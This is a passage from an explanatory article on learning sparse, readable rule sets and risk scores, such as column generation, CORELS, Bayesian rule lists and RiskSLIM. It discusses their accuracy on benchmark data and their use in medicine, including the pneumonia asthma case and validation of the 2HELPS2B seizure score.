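The linear program for a single clause can still return fractions, such as 0.6 of "pressure under 130" and 0.4 of "pressure under 140". An earlier method kept every condition above a cut-off such as 0.2. In this example it would keep both and be penalized for two conditions, although anyone under 130 is also under 140. Su and colleagues instead take one measurement at a time, starting with the one whose fractions have the largest total. For each measurement, they try every combination of conditions that isn't redundant and keep the one with the lowest objective value. With ten thresholds there are 66 to try: no condition, 20 one-sided limits and 45 ranges with a lower and an upper limit. On sonar data, this change alone cut the test error of a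 one-clause rule from 30.3% to 25.5%.

### Results on ten data sets

In a 2016 paper, Su and colleagues tested both algorithms with up to five clauses. They split each data set into ten parts, learned a rule from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. To choose θ from values between 0.0001 and 50, they ran a second cross-validation inside the nine training parts. This nested cross-validation keeps the test cases out of the choice of θ.

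In 2015, Su's group reported the lowest test error among 18 values of θ, which amounts to choosing θ after seeing the results. With that approach, alternating minimization had an error of 22.7% on the Pima diabetes data, compared with 23.8% under nested cross-validation, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

The table gives the test error and the average number of feature conditions for six of the ten data sets. C5.0 is a decision tree program that can convert its trees into rules, and RIPPER is a rule learner from 1995 that builds its rules greedily, one at a time.

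| Data | Alternating minimization | Block coordinate descent | RIPPER | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 23.8%, 2.0 | 26.8%, 2.2 | 24.9%, 5.0 | 24.9%, 38.2 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 6.5%, 11.9 | 6.2%, 13.6 | 7.4%, 6.0 | 6.5%, 15.8 |
| Parkinson's (voices) | 15.9%, 12.6 | 12.8%, 8.2 | 10.7%, 6.0 | 16.4%, 16.6 |
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 17.0%, 22.3 | 17.4%, 11.4 | 15.1%, 110.0 | 14.1%, 366.7 |
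| ILPD (liver patients) | 28.6%, 0.0 | 28.6%, 0.0 | 31.9%, 7.0 | 30.5%, 45.5 |
| Transfusion (blood donors) | 23.8%, 0.0 | 23.8%, 0.0 | 21.5%, 5.0 | 21.7%, 6.7 |

Pima is the best example of a sparse rule working well, because two conditions predicted diabetes about as well as C5.0's 38. The short rule did better by 1.1 percentage points, but this is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it shows no more than a tie, which is still impressive for such a short rule. For comparison, giving all 768 patients the same answer would be wrong about 35% of the time.

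On MAGIC, C5.0's longer rules classified about three more signals in every hundred correctly, but they used 16 times as many conditions, 367 in all. Nobody will read that many, but someone who only wants the signals sorted has no reason to give up the extra accuracy.

The two new algorithms optimize a principled objective, but in these tests they did not reliably beat RIPPER, a twenty-year-old heuristic. Averaged over the ten data sets, RIPPER ranked ahead of both on accuracy and level with alternating minimization on length. Su and colleagues acknowledge that RIPPER looks slightly stronger on the eight smaller data sets. Their algorithms had a clear advantage in length only on the two large ones, where RIPPER used 92 and 110 conditions.

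### The rule that gives no reasons

On the liver and transfusion data, the learned rules had an average of 0.0 features. A rule without features gives everyone the same prediction. The error rates are exactly those of always predicting the larger class, which for the transfusion data is wrong for 178 of the 748 blood donors, or 23.8%.

The objective permits such a rule because it penalizes conditions and doesn't reward having any. In the table of six patients, flagging nobody has a total penalty of 3, one for each man who became ill. The rule "Smokes" has a penalty of 2 + θ, so when θ exceeds 1, flagging nobody has the lowest penalty. For the blood donors, the training data contain about 160 cases from the smaller class, so the best rule that ignores every feature has a penalty of at most about 160. At the highest θ the researchers allowed, 50, four conditions alone add a penalty of 200.

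But the inner cross-validation could have set θ as low as 0.0001, so the rules with features presumably did no better on cases they hadn't learned from. For the liver data, the high θ was a sound choice as far as accuracy goes, since no other method in the comparison had an error below 28.6%. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) reports an error of about 30% even for a random forest. For the donor data, better rules were possible, since RIPPER reached an error of 21.5% with five conditions.

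The 2016 paper reports the zeros without discussing them, although they are a problem for its argument. A rule that is right about 71% of liver patients but gives a doctor no information gets an excellent score for sparsity, even though its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. One remedy is to penalize mistakes about the smaller class more heavily, so that a rule that ignores that class no longer scores well. Dash and colleagues mention this possibility but don't pursue it. It matters even more in fraud detection, where positive cases are far rarer and researchers have built rule learners with other objectives.

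### Could a doctor use the Parkinson's rule?

A rule can also contain several features and still give a doctor little to work with. The example that Su and colleagues print predicts that a person has Parkinson's disease in either of two situations:

- The voice has a fractal scaling exponent above −6.7.
- The highest vocal frequency is under 236.4 Hz AND the lowest is under 181.0 Hz AND the shimmer is under 0.0361 AND the recurrence period density entropy is under 0.480.

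The most familiar of these measurements is vocal frequency, or pitch. But most men's voices are lower than most women's, so a typical man meets both pitch conditions whether or not he is ill. Shimmer is the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. A speech therapist may know of it, but a neurologist can't judge it by ear.

The first clause probably names the wrong measurement. In the public data, the fractal scaling exponent lies between about 0.57 and 0.83, so every voice is above −6.7 and the clause would diagnose everybody. The threshold fits a different column, a measure of pitch variation that does take negative values. A short rule makes such a mistake visible to a reader who knows what values to expect, but a doctor unfamiliar with this measurement could not notice it.

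The second clause is also easy to misread, because both algorithms fit a clause to the ill patients whom the other clauses don't already account for. Low shimmer may therefore describe only the patients left over from the first clause, while a doctor would naturally take it as a general sign of the disease.

This rule serves only one of the three uses that Su's group gave for a doctor's reasons, and only partly, because the doctor can compare the pitch conditions with existing knowledge. The rule doesn't suggest a treatment, and telling patients that their voice has low recurrence entropy doesn't help them. The error rate is also less reliable than it seems. The data consist of about six recordings from each of 31 people, and the paper doesn't say that the tests kept each person's recordings together, so most of the test recordings may come from people whose voices were also in the training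 data.

### Column generation

Two years later, Dash, Wei and a colleague at IBM found a way to search all possible clauses and sometimes prove that no better rule set exists. In their method, each clause is either included whole or left out. In their example, a customer's credit risk is high if they have fewer than five accounts, or if they have at least seven accounts and a debt above $1,000.

Their loss differs slightly from the earlier one. A missed positive case adds 1 to the loss, and a negative case adds 1 for every chosen clause that it satisfies. In place of θ, the user sets a limit on complexity, which is the number of clauses plus the total number of conditions in them.

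With a hundred features there are about 10³⁰ possible clauses, too many to list. Column generation avoids listing them by passing information between two problems:

1. The master problem starts with a small collection of clauses and chooses the best combination of them, with fractions allowed. Its solution also puts a price on each positive case, roughly the amount by which the loss would fall if somebody caught that case for free. It puts another price on each unit of complexity.
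2. The pricing problem uses these prices to look for a missing clause that would improve the solution. If it finds one, the master problem adds the clause to its collection and solves again.

The value of a missing clause is easy to compute:

reduced cost = negative cases it flags − prices of the positive cases it catches + price of its complexity

Suppose a clause with two conditions (so a complexity of 3) catches ten positive cases and flags three negative ones. If each positive case has a weight of 0.6 and each unit of complexity has a weight of 0.5, the clause's reduced cost is 3 − 6 + 1.5 = −1.5. Because this is below zero, adding the clause can lower the loss.

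When no clause with a negative reduced cost exists, the solution to the master problem is the best fractional solution over all 10³⁰ clauses, even though the master problem includes only a few hundred of them. The loss of this solution is a lower bound on the loss of any real rule set. If it is 41.3, no rule set can have a loss below 42, because real losses are whole numbers. A rule set with a loss of 42 is therefore the best possible on the training data, and one with a loss of 45 is at most 3 worse than the best.

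Dash and colleagues could run this method to completion on data sets with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred features. With more data, the pricing problem takes too long, so they stopped it after a time limit and searched for short clauses with a quick heuristic. For the largest data sets, they also solved the pricing problem on a random sample of cases and features. The method still produces a rule set under these limits, but usually without the proof.

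They compared column generation on 15 data sets with both of Su's algorithms and with a Bayesian method. Column generation gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of them, and no other method did so on more than two. In the tic-tac-toe data set, the task is to tell from the final board whether the first player has won. Column generation was right every time, and alternating minimization was right 84.3% of the time. Column generation's rule had a complexity of 32. A rule with one clause for each of the eight winning lines, and three conditions in each clause, has a complexity of 8 × (1 + 3) = 32, so the program had evidently learned the winning lines.

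RIPPER again competed well with column generation, winning on accuracy about as often as it lost, but column generation tended to find simpler rules on the larger data sets. On MAGIC, column generation reached 85.3% accuracy with a complexity of 93, while RIPPER reached 84.5% with a complexity of 177. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, both reached about 90%, with a complexity of 10 for column generation and 56 for RIPPER. Su's algorithms again returned rules with no features for the liver patients and the blood donors. Column generation used features for the liver patients, which made it slightly less accurate than predicting the same class for every patient.

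### Rule lists with a certificate

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presented CORELS, a program for learning rule lists, where order matters. CORELS minimises the errors plus a penalty for each line of the list, and it proves that no other list would score better. Earlier methods, including the Bayesian one that Letham's group used for strokes, could find accurate lists but couldn't show how far these were from the best.

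CORELS first collects candidate lines, such as "male AND aged 18 to 20". It then builds lists from the top down, discarding unfinished ones as soon as it can rule them out. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, and a list's score is its number of errors plus 10 for each line, with lower scores being better. The best list so far has three lines and 300 errors, so its score is 330. If the two lines of an unfinished list have already misclassified 315 people, later lines can't change those predictions, because the first line that fits a person determines the prediction. The unfinished list will therefore score at least 315 + 20 = 335, so CORELS discards it along with the millions of lists that begin the same way. When two unfinished lists contain the same lines in a different order, CORELS continues only with the better one.

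The best-known result concerns people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and whether they would offend again within two years:

- If aged 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

Lists like this were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula for the same purpose. On data sets with thousands of people and hundreds of candidate lines, Angelino and colleagues usually found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove it was the best. They warn that the lists are not causal models and shouldn't guide policy, partly because they ignore the different harms of false positives and false negatives.

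A certificate helps test the claim that no short rule could do an opaque model's job, because the best possible short rule settles the question, at least for the training data. But that rule is the best only among lists made from the candidate lines. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared methods across 42 data sets, using a score that counts every class equally. CORELS averaged 65.9, and ordinary greedy decision trees averaged 73.5. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but only when there are few features, because the number of candidate lines grows exponentially with the number of features.

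### What newer methods guarantee

Su's first objective, the number of mistakes plus a penalty for each condition, was too hard to solve directly in 2015 but is now feasible for small data sets. Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use a modern solver on an objective of the same form without relaxing it to fractions. They removed most of the yes-or-no variables that earlier versions needed. If the solver finishes, the rule set is the best possible for the chosen number of clauses. On nine data sets with 435 to 8,124 cases, and with time limits from half a minute to two hours, the method was at least as accurate as every competitor, averaging 99.0% against 94.3% for RIPPER. However, several of these data sets are puzzles or games with an exact underlying rule, which favors a method that searches for such a rule.

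The solver made slower progress on census data with more than 48,000 people. When it started from nothing, its accuracy was 76.07% after five minutes and had not improved after fifteen. That is the share of people in the larger class, so the solver was presumably still giving everyone the same answer. After two hours it reached 80.3%. When it started from RIPPER's rule set instead, it reached 84.8% within five minutes and 85.2% after two hours. At this size the exact method can't prove that a rule set is optimal, and it is mainly useful for improving the rules found by the older greedy method.

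In *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, Hong and Chen (2026) learn only a single clause, which has two conditions in their tests. The clause should cover as many cases as possible, but the penalty for each wrongly covered case is ten times the credit for a covered one. The tests used 15 data sets on health and credit, none with more than 1,000 cases. For 80 hepatitis patients or 520 people with possible diabetes, the program took under four seconds to prove that its clause was the best. For the 768 Pima patients, it typically reached its ten-minute limit before completing the proof.

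Their results also show that what is proved about the training data may not hold for new cases. On heart disease, the optimised clause predicted the correct label for 97.9% of the training patients it covered, but only 80.0% of the test patients it covered. A quick heuristic that the researchers used as a starting point found a broader clause, which was correct for 92.6% in training and 94.4% in the test. The drop was smaller with 1,000 German credit applications, where the optimised clause went from 93.6% to 88.3%. With so few cases, a thorough search can easily find clauses that fit the training data by chance.

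Column generation can now also guarantee the best solution. *Exact and Efficient Methods for Identifying Carcinogenic Multi-Hit Gene Combinations* (2026) uses it to look for combinations of genes that lead to cancer, each of which works like a clause. Whenever the solution to the master problem contains fractions, the program splits the problem into smaller ones and continues until it reaches the best solution. This is practical partly because the number of genes in a combination is fixed in advance. The pricing problem is NP-hard when clauses can have any length, but when their length is fixed, the solving time grows much more slowly with the size of the data.

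For larger data sets, researchers mostly give up on proving that a rule is the best possible and instead train rules like neural networks, by many small adjustments. In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) train a small network and then convert its parts exactly into rule sets, a method they tested on 28 data sets. The exact conversion guarantees that the printed rule always agrees with the trained model, though a better rule may still exist.

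Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained a method called FLARE on up to 100,000 cases. Each rule adds or subtracts points, and FLARE predicts the class with the most points. A condition can also be partly true, so that a person of 27 counts as 92% "young". The compact version has about 33 rules, with an average of 1.4 conditions each. Across the 42 data sets, the only rule learner that scored higher than this version was RuleFit, an older method that also adds up weighted rules. RuleFit's lead was small, and it used 378 rules. The reason for a FLARE prediction is a list of points, much like the Framingham sheet, rather than a single clause.

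They also tried picking rules at random and learning only the points. The resulting model was more accurate than every published method of the same type that they tested. If random conditions do that well, a condition's presence in a weighted model is weak evidence that it matters.

Explaining why a patient falls outside a rule set may require one failed condition from every clause. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore restrict themselves to rule sets whose opposite is also a rule set with short clauses. This guarantees a short reason for every prediction, whether positive or negative. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* presents algorithms that guarantee a minimum performance on coverage, so that fewer cases fall outside the rules. The average share of cases its rules covered was more than 2.5 times that of the next best method.

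A program can also return all the rule lists that are nearly as good as the best one, instead of just the best. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) mainly shows how to quickly approximate the full set of near-optimal decision trees. It also proves that a modified version of its algorithm finds every near-optimal rule list up to a chosen length. A doctor could then reject a list that relies on an unfamiliar voice measurement and look for an equally good one that uses something the clinic already records.

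## Learned rules in medicine

The best-known mistake exposed by a readable rule comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. About 11% of the patients in one of the project's data sets died.

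### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate of the learning methods the project compared. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Another, less accurate program learned if-then rules. One of its rules assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

Doctors would find the rule odd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in the slides of a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their risk.

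More testing on the same records could not have revealed this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals treated 1,000 asthmatics intensively and 50 died, but 200 would have died at home. The program learns a 5% risk of death. The researchers then test it on held-back records of 300 other asthmatics, of whom 15 died, again 5%. The prediction is right for patients who get intensive care, and every patient in the test got it. A model that gave the correct risk for staying at home, 20%, would have looked badly wrong.

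A reader could spot the error because doctors knew why asthmatics survived, which the outcome data did not show. Researchers can also test a neural network for the same fault by changing "asthma" from true to false and comparing the predictions, but only after somebody has thought of asthma. With the rule, they could notice the problem by reading it, without having to guess.

They assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see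 the weight on asthma and change it to zero or to a positive number.

A doctor has to choose the right number, because the records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to estimate it. The repaired model should also be slightly less accurate on the old records, in which asthmatics did survive more often, so someone who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would pick the dangerous one.

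The researchers saw the asthma pattern in a readable model and inferred that the opaque one had it too. Later accounts often change this story. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, write that a black-box model learned the pattern. The original story is a better argument for readable rules than the altered version.

The case also shows that sparse rules can expose only the errors they contain, while other patterns in the data can still mislead a larger model trained on the same data. In 2015 Caruana's group trained a new model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was a generalized additive model, which draws one curve for each feature and adds up a patient's values on the curves. The model found the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of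 chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the science association AAAS, so nobody had noticed those problems at the time.

The additive model had 56 curves and charts, far more to read than a short rule list, but its AUC of 0.858 was the highest in the 2015 comparison. A random forest reached 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843.

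### How a Bayesian rule list is built

The rule learner in the pneumonia project did not show how certain its rules were. Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that Letham and colleagues published in 2015, attaches a risk and a margin of uncertainty to every line of a rule list.

**Collecting candidates.** A standard program searches the records for combinations of conditions that occur often enough to be useful. In the stroke study, Letham's group allowed at most two conditions per combination and got about 2,200 candidates. The final list can only contain lines from this collection.

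The method can be set to favour short lists. Before looking at who had a stroke, it gives every possible list a starting probability, called the prior. The user states how many lines a list should have and how many conditions should be in each line. Letham's group chose three lines and one condition. With that setting, the probability that a list has three lines (not counting the default) is 22%, compared with 5% for six lines and less than 0.1% for ten.

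**Scoring the fit.** The method then measures each list's fit, which is how probable the patients' actual outcomes would be under that list. For example, if one group contains ten patients, five of whom had a stroke, the formula in the paper gives their outcomes a probability of 1 in 2,772. A line that puts the five stroke patients into a group of their own raises it to 1 in 36. A line that picks out four patients, two of whom had strokes, lowers it to 1 in 4,200, because half the patients in each group had strokes, just as before the split. Useless lines therefore lower the fit, even before the prior is applied. Multiplying the fit by the prior gives the list's final score, which is proportional to its probability given the data (the posterior).

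**Sampling.** There are too many possible lists to score them all, so the program starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving, adding or removing a line. It usually accepts changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts changes that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck. After enough steps, it visits each list roughly in proportion to the list's probability. In the stroke study this took 50,000 to 100,000 steps. The program then averages the lengths of the lists it visited and prints the most probable list of about that length.

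The risk on each line is estimated from the patients who reach that line. If 100 patients reach it and 23 of them had a stroke, the estimate is (23 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 23.5%, and there is a 95% probability that the true risk lies between about 16% and 32%. Ten times as many patients with the same share of strokes would shrink that interval from 16 percentage points to about 5. A doctor can therefore tell from the width of the interval which lines are based on few patients.

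One can also let all the visited lists vote, which predicts slightly better but makes the model opaque, like a random forest.

### Predicting strokes in atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. Doctors have long estimated that risk with CHADS2, a point score whose developers calibrated it on 1,733 patients. Letham's group took insurance records of 12,586 patients with a new diagnosis, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year. The program could choose from 4,148 features: every drug and condition in the records, plus age and sex. It learned this list in one of five rounds of testing:

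| The first line that fits decides | Stroke within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (usually an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
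| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The list has six lines above the default because the data outweighed the prior, which favoured three. The lists from the other four rounds were the same length and shared many lines with this one.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| All sampled lists voting | 0.775 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
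| Support vector machine (opaque) | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 |

The single list scored 0.018 below the random forest, a small loss for a model short enough to fit on a card. It also clearly beat both medical scores, including CHA2DS2-VASc, a later extension of CHADS2 with three more risk factors. But the list had an advantage over the medical scores, because it learned from patients in the same database as the test patients, while the scores were developed elsewhere. When Letham's group trained and tested on the 4,218 men alone, the list's lead over CHADS2 nearly disappeared (0.738 against 0.730).

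The high risks at the top of the list should also be read with some caution. CHADS2 gives its highest-scoring patients a risk of 18%, while the list gives anyone with a recorded cerebrovascular disorder a risk of 48%. Insurance records are kept for billing, so a claim for the care of an old stroke may look like a new stroke. If so, part of the list predicts continued care for old strokes rather than new ones. The method's intervals don't cover that kind of error, because they only measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of patients.

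### Lists that put the highest risk first

A doctor who reads the stroke list from the top can't stop early, because the default line, which covers patients who match no earlier rule, carries a higher risk than the line above it. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2015) require the risk to fall from each line to the next.

They build this requirement into the arithmetic. The program starts with the odds for the bottom line, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then works upward, multiplying the odds of each line by a factor of at least 1 to get the odds of the line above, so the odds can never rise from one line to the next down the list. Much as with Bayesian rule lists, the program searches for the lines by making random changes to a list built from ready-made candidates.

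Wang and Rudin tried it on about 8,000 patients of a US hospital, to predict who would return within 30 days of going home. The records had more than 30 features, of which the learned list used seven:

| The first line that fits decides | Readmitted | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bed sores and missed appointments | 33.3% | 770 |
| Poor prognosis and needs maximum care | 28.4% | 278 |
| Poor condition and missed appointments | 24.6% | 337 |
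| Bed sores | 19.8% | 308 |
| Suicidal or violent thoughts, and missed appointments | 18.2% | 291 |
| Needs maximum care | 13.8% | 477 |
| Missed appointments | 6.0% | 1,127 |
| Mood problems | 4.5% | 1,325 |
| Everyone else | 0.9% | 3,031 |

A nurse who has time to follow up only some of these patients can read the first six lines and ignore the rest. Those lines cover 31% of the patients and, based on the table's percentages, about 80% of the readmissions. The program learned the list from these same patients, so it would probably fit new patients a little less well.

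In tests on held-back patients, the falling lists had an average AUC of 0.80, against 0.79 for a random forest and 0.82 for logistic regression. The requirement reduced performance very little here, but it had a larger effect on some other data, such as a set of spam emails, where the falling list reached 0.91 and the random forest 0.97.

As in any rule list, each line covers only patients who fit none of the lines above it, so the complete reason for "Mood problems: 4.5%" is that the patient has mood problems and matches no earlier line.

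### Rules beside point scores

Doctors already use sparse models, mostly point scores like the Framingham sheet for heart disease. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The yearly stroke risk is 1.9% for a total of zero, 4.0% for two and 18.2% for six. A panel of experts chose the factors and the points.

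A woman of 76 with high blood pressure and diabetes but no other condition gets 3 points on CHADS2, which corresponds to a risk of 5.9%. Her doctor can see what each factor adds to the score. On the stroke list, she reaches the last line, with a risk of 8.7%, only because she is over 70 and has none of the listed conditions. The list doesn't include high blood pressure or diabetes.

The list's advantage is that each percentage comes from patients who fit that line, whereas a point score treats all patients with the same total alike. On CHADS2, an earlier stroke counts as much as high blood pressure and diabetes together. Adding points can be misleading in practice. Letham's group cite a study of CHA2DS2-VASc in which the estimated stroke risk was 9.6% for patients with 7 points but only 6.7% for those with 8.

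Rule lists and scores like CHADS2 both use cut-offs, but the predicted risk can jump much more at a cut-off in a rule list. On the stroke list, a 60-year-old man with paralysis of one side and none of the other listed conditions has a predicted risk of 4.6%, because the first rule that fits him is the one for people aged 70 or under. At 61 his predicted risk is 58.9%. Few patients have that combination of records, but smaller jumps are common. A list that Wang and Rudin learned for lumps found in mammograms gives an irregularly shaped lump a 63% chance of being cancer in most women under 60 and an 85% chance from age 60. On CHADS2, turning 75 adds one point, which raises the risk from 1.9% to 2.8% for someone with no other risk factors and never raises it by more than 6 percentage points.

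A doctor can reduce this problem by checking what the model would predict on the other side of a nearby cut-off. Caruana's additive model largely avoids the problem, because its curves can rise gradually with age. When his group replaced the measurements with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 73 to 75 and 76 to 79, the AUC fell by about 0.01. That loss is modest, but it is measured over all patients, so predictions for those near a boundary could have worsened more.

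Rules lose their advantage for doctors when there are too many of them. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, note that rule-based clinical models often grow to hundreds of rules, and propose drawing a network of the features that work together in them. (Verda works for Rulex, which develops rule-learning software.) The network helps a researcher see which features matter across the data set, but it doesn't give a doctor the reason for one patient's prediction.

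Programs can also learn point scores from data. Developers of medical scores commonly fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, which can make the predicted risks inaccurate. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, a method that searches directly for the best small whole numbers and penalizes each feature used. RiskSLIM can also prove that no better score exists under the limits the user has set. If a hospital insists on at most five features and the best possible score still performs badly, the hospital knows that its limit is the cause.

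### A learned score in hospital use

Letham's group and Wang and Rudin tested their lists on patients held back from the same records they used for training. Before relying on a list, a hospital would also want to know whether it works on patients elsewhere, whether doctors act differently when they have it, and whether patients are better off as a result. The learned model with the most evidence on these questions is 2HELPS2B, a point score for seizures that researchers built with RiskSLIM.

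Many seizures in hospital patients cause no visible convulsions, and only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, reveals them. Monitoring someone for days takes scarce equipment and staff. 2HELPS2B uses six features to predict whether a seizure will occur. An earlier or suspected seizure is worth one point, four patterns in the EEG are worth one point each, and a fifth pattern, brief rhythmic discharges, is worth two. The printed risks follow a simple formula:

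risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

With no points this gives 4.7%, and each further point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7.

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (2020), Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at five American hospitals and one in Brussels.

| Points | Predicted risk | Had a seizure, original 5,427 recordings | Had a seizure, 2,111 new patients |
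|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The score performed almost as well on the new patients as on the original ones, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82, a difference that chance could explain. The risks it predicted were slightly too low at almost every point total. This matters most at 2 points, where a third of patients had a seizure.

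Struck's group also found that the first hour of recording is enough to calculate a useful score. Of the patients with no points and no seizure in that hour, 3.1% had a seizure later. The group recommends stopping after the first hour for these patients, monitoring those with one point for 12 hours, and monitoring those with two or more for at least 24 hours. Patterns that repeat more than twice a second add one point, so a small difference in speed near that cut-off can change the recommendation from one hour of monitoring to 12.

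All of this evidence is retrospective, since the researchers read old EEG reports and nobody's care depended on the score. Others have tested the score in the same way on other groups, including people with acute brain injuries (Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) and patients in medical intensive care who had only a routine EEG (*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, 2025). A study from October 2026, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, examines whether the score is also related to waking up after sedation and to deaths in hospital, outcomes it was not built to predict.

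In January 2025, EEG specialists at the University of Texas Medical Branch began adding the score and the recommended monitoring time to their reports. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared care in the two months before the change with care in the four months after it, for patients with up to 2 points and no seizures.

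| Points | Average monitoring before | Average monitoring after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla's group had aimed to reduce monitoring time by 30% and report a reduction of 22.5%, which matches the fall from 28 hours in December to the lowest monthly average, in February. The averages in the table fell by less, from 26.6 hours per patient to 22.6, or 15%, or by 19% after allowing for the later patients' higher scores. Doctors evidently took some notice of the score, but they still monitored patients with no points for 16 times as long as it recommended. Some doctors had other reasons to continue, such as judging the chances of recovery after a cardiac arrest.

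The study had no control group, so something else may have shortened the monitoring, such as the reminders the specialists received or a general effort to save time. Its safety results are somewhat reassuring. All 18 adults who had seizures after the change had scored above 2, and the records of the others mention no visible seizures after monitoring ended. But silent seizures show up only on an EEG, so any that occurred after monitoring ended would have been missed. Valaparla and colleagues call patients with 2 points "low-risk", whereas Struck's group place them in the high-risk category.

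It is unknown whether the score improves patients' outcomes, and an improvement may be hard to show. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, a 2022 review, describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizure activity, but about as many patients died within six months in each group. If much longer monitoring doesn't measurably save lives, a score that adjusts the length of monitoring probably won't either. The score probably still helps by letting the same machines and staff serve more patients.

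### Rules for who benefits from a treatment

A program can also learn rules about the effects of a treatment, while the rules and scores above only predict outcomes. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* starts from another model's estimates of how much each person would benefit, ideally based on a randomized experiment. It then searches for a short rule set that describes a group with a large benefit.

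The smallest groups tend to show the largest benefits, so the method has to weigh size against benefit. Leaving out some rescaling, its score is:

score = (share of patients covered)^α × average benefit

The user chooses α. Suppose one rule covers 20% of patients and improves their survival by 10 percentage points, while another covers 50% and improves it by 6. The narrower rule scores higher when α is 0.5 (4.5 against 4.2), but the broader rule scores higher when α is 1 (3 against 2). Running the program with several values of α gives a doctor or health service a choice of rules, ranging from ones that help a few patients greatly to ones that help many patients somewhat.

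Such a rule is closer to what a doctor needs when choosing a treatment, but its conditions only describe who benefits and may not cause the benefit. Some groups will also seem to benefit just by chance. The paper's remedy is to learn the rule from one part of the data and measure the benefit in the other.

The paper illustrates the method on simulated and existing data, so its evidence is retrospective, like that for the stroke and readmission lists. To find out whether the rule improves care, researchers would have to run a trial in which some doctors use the rule to choose the treatment and others choose as they do now.

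## Learned rules in fraud auditing and payment fraud

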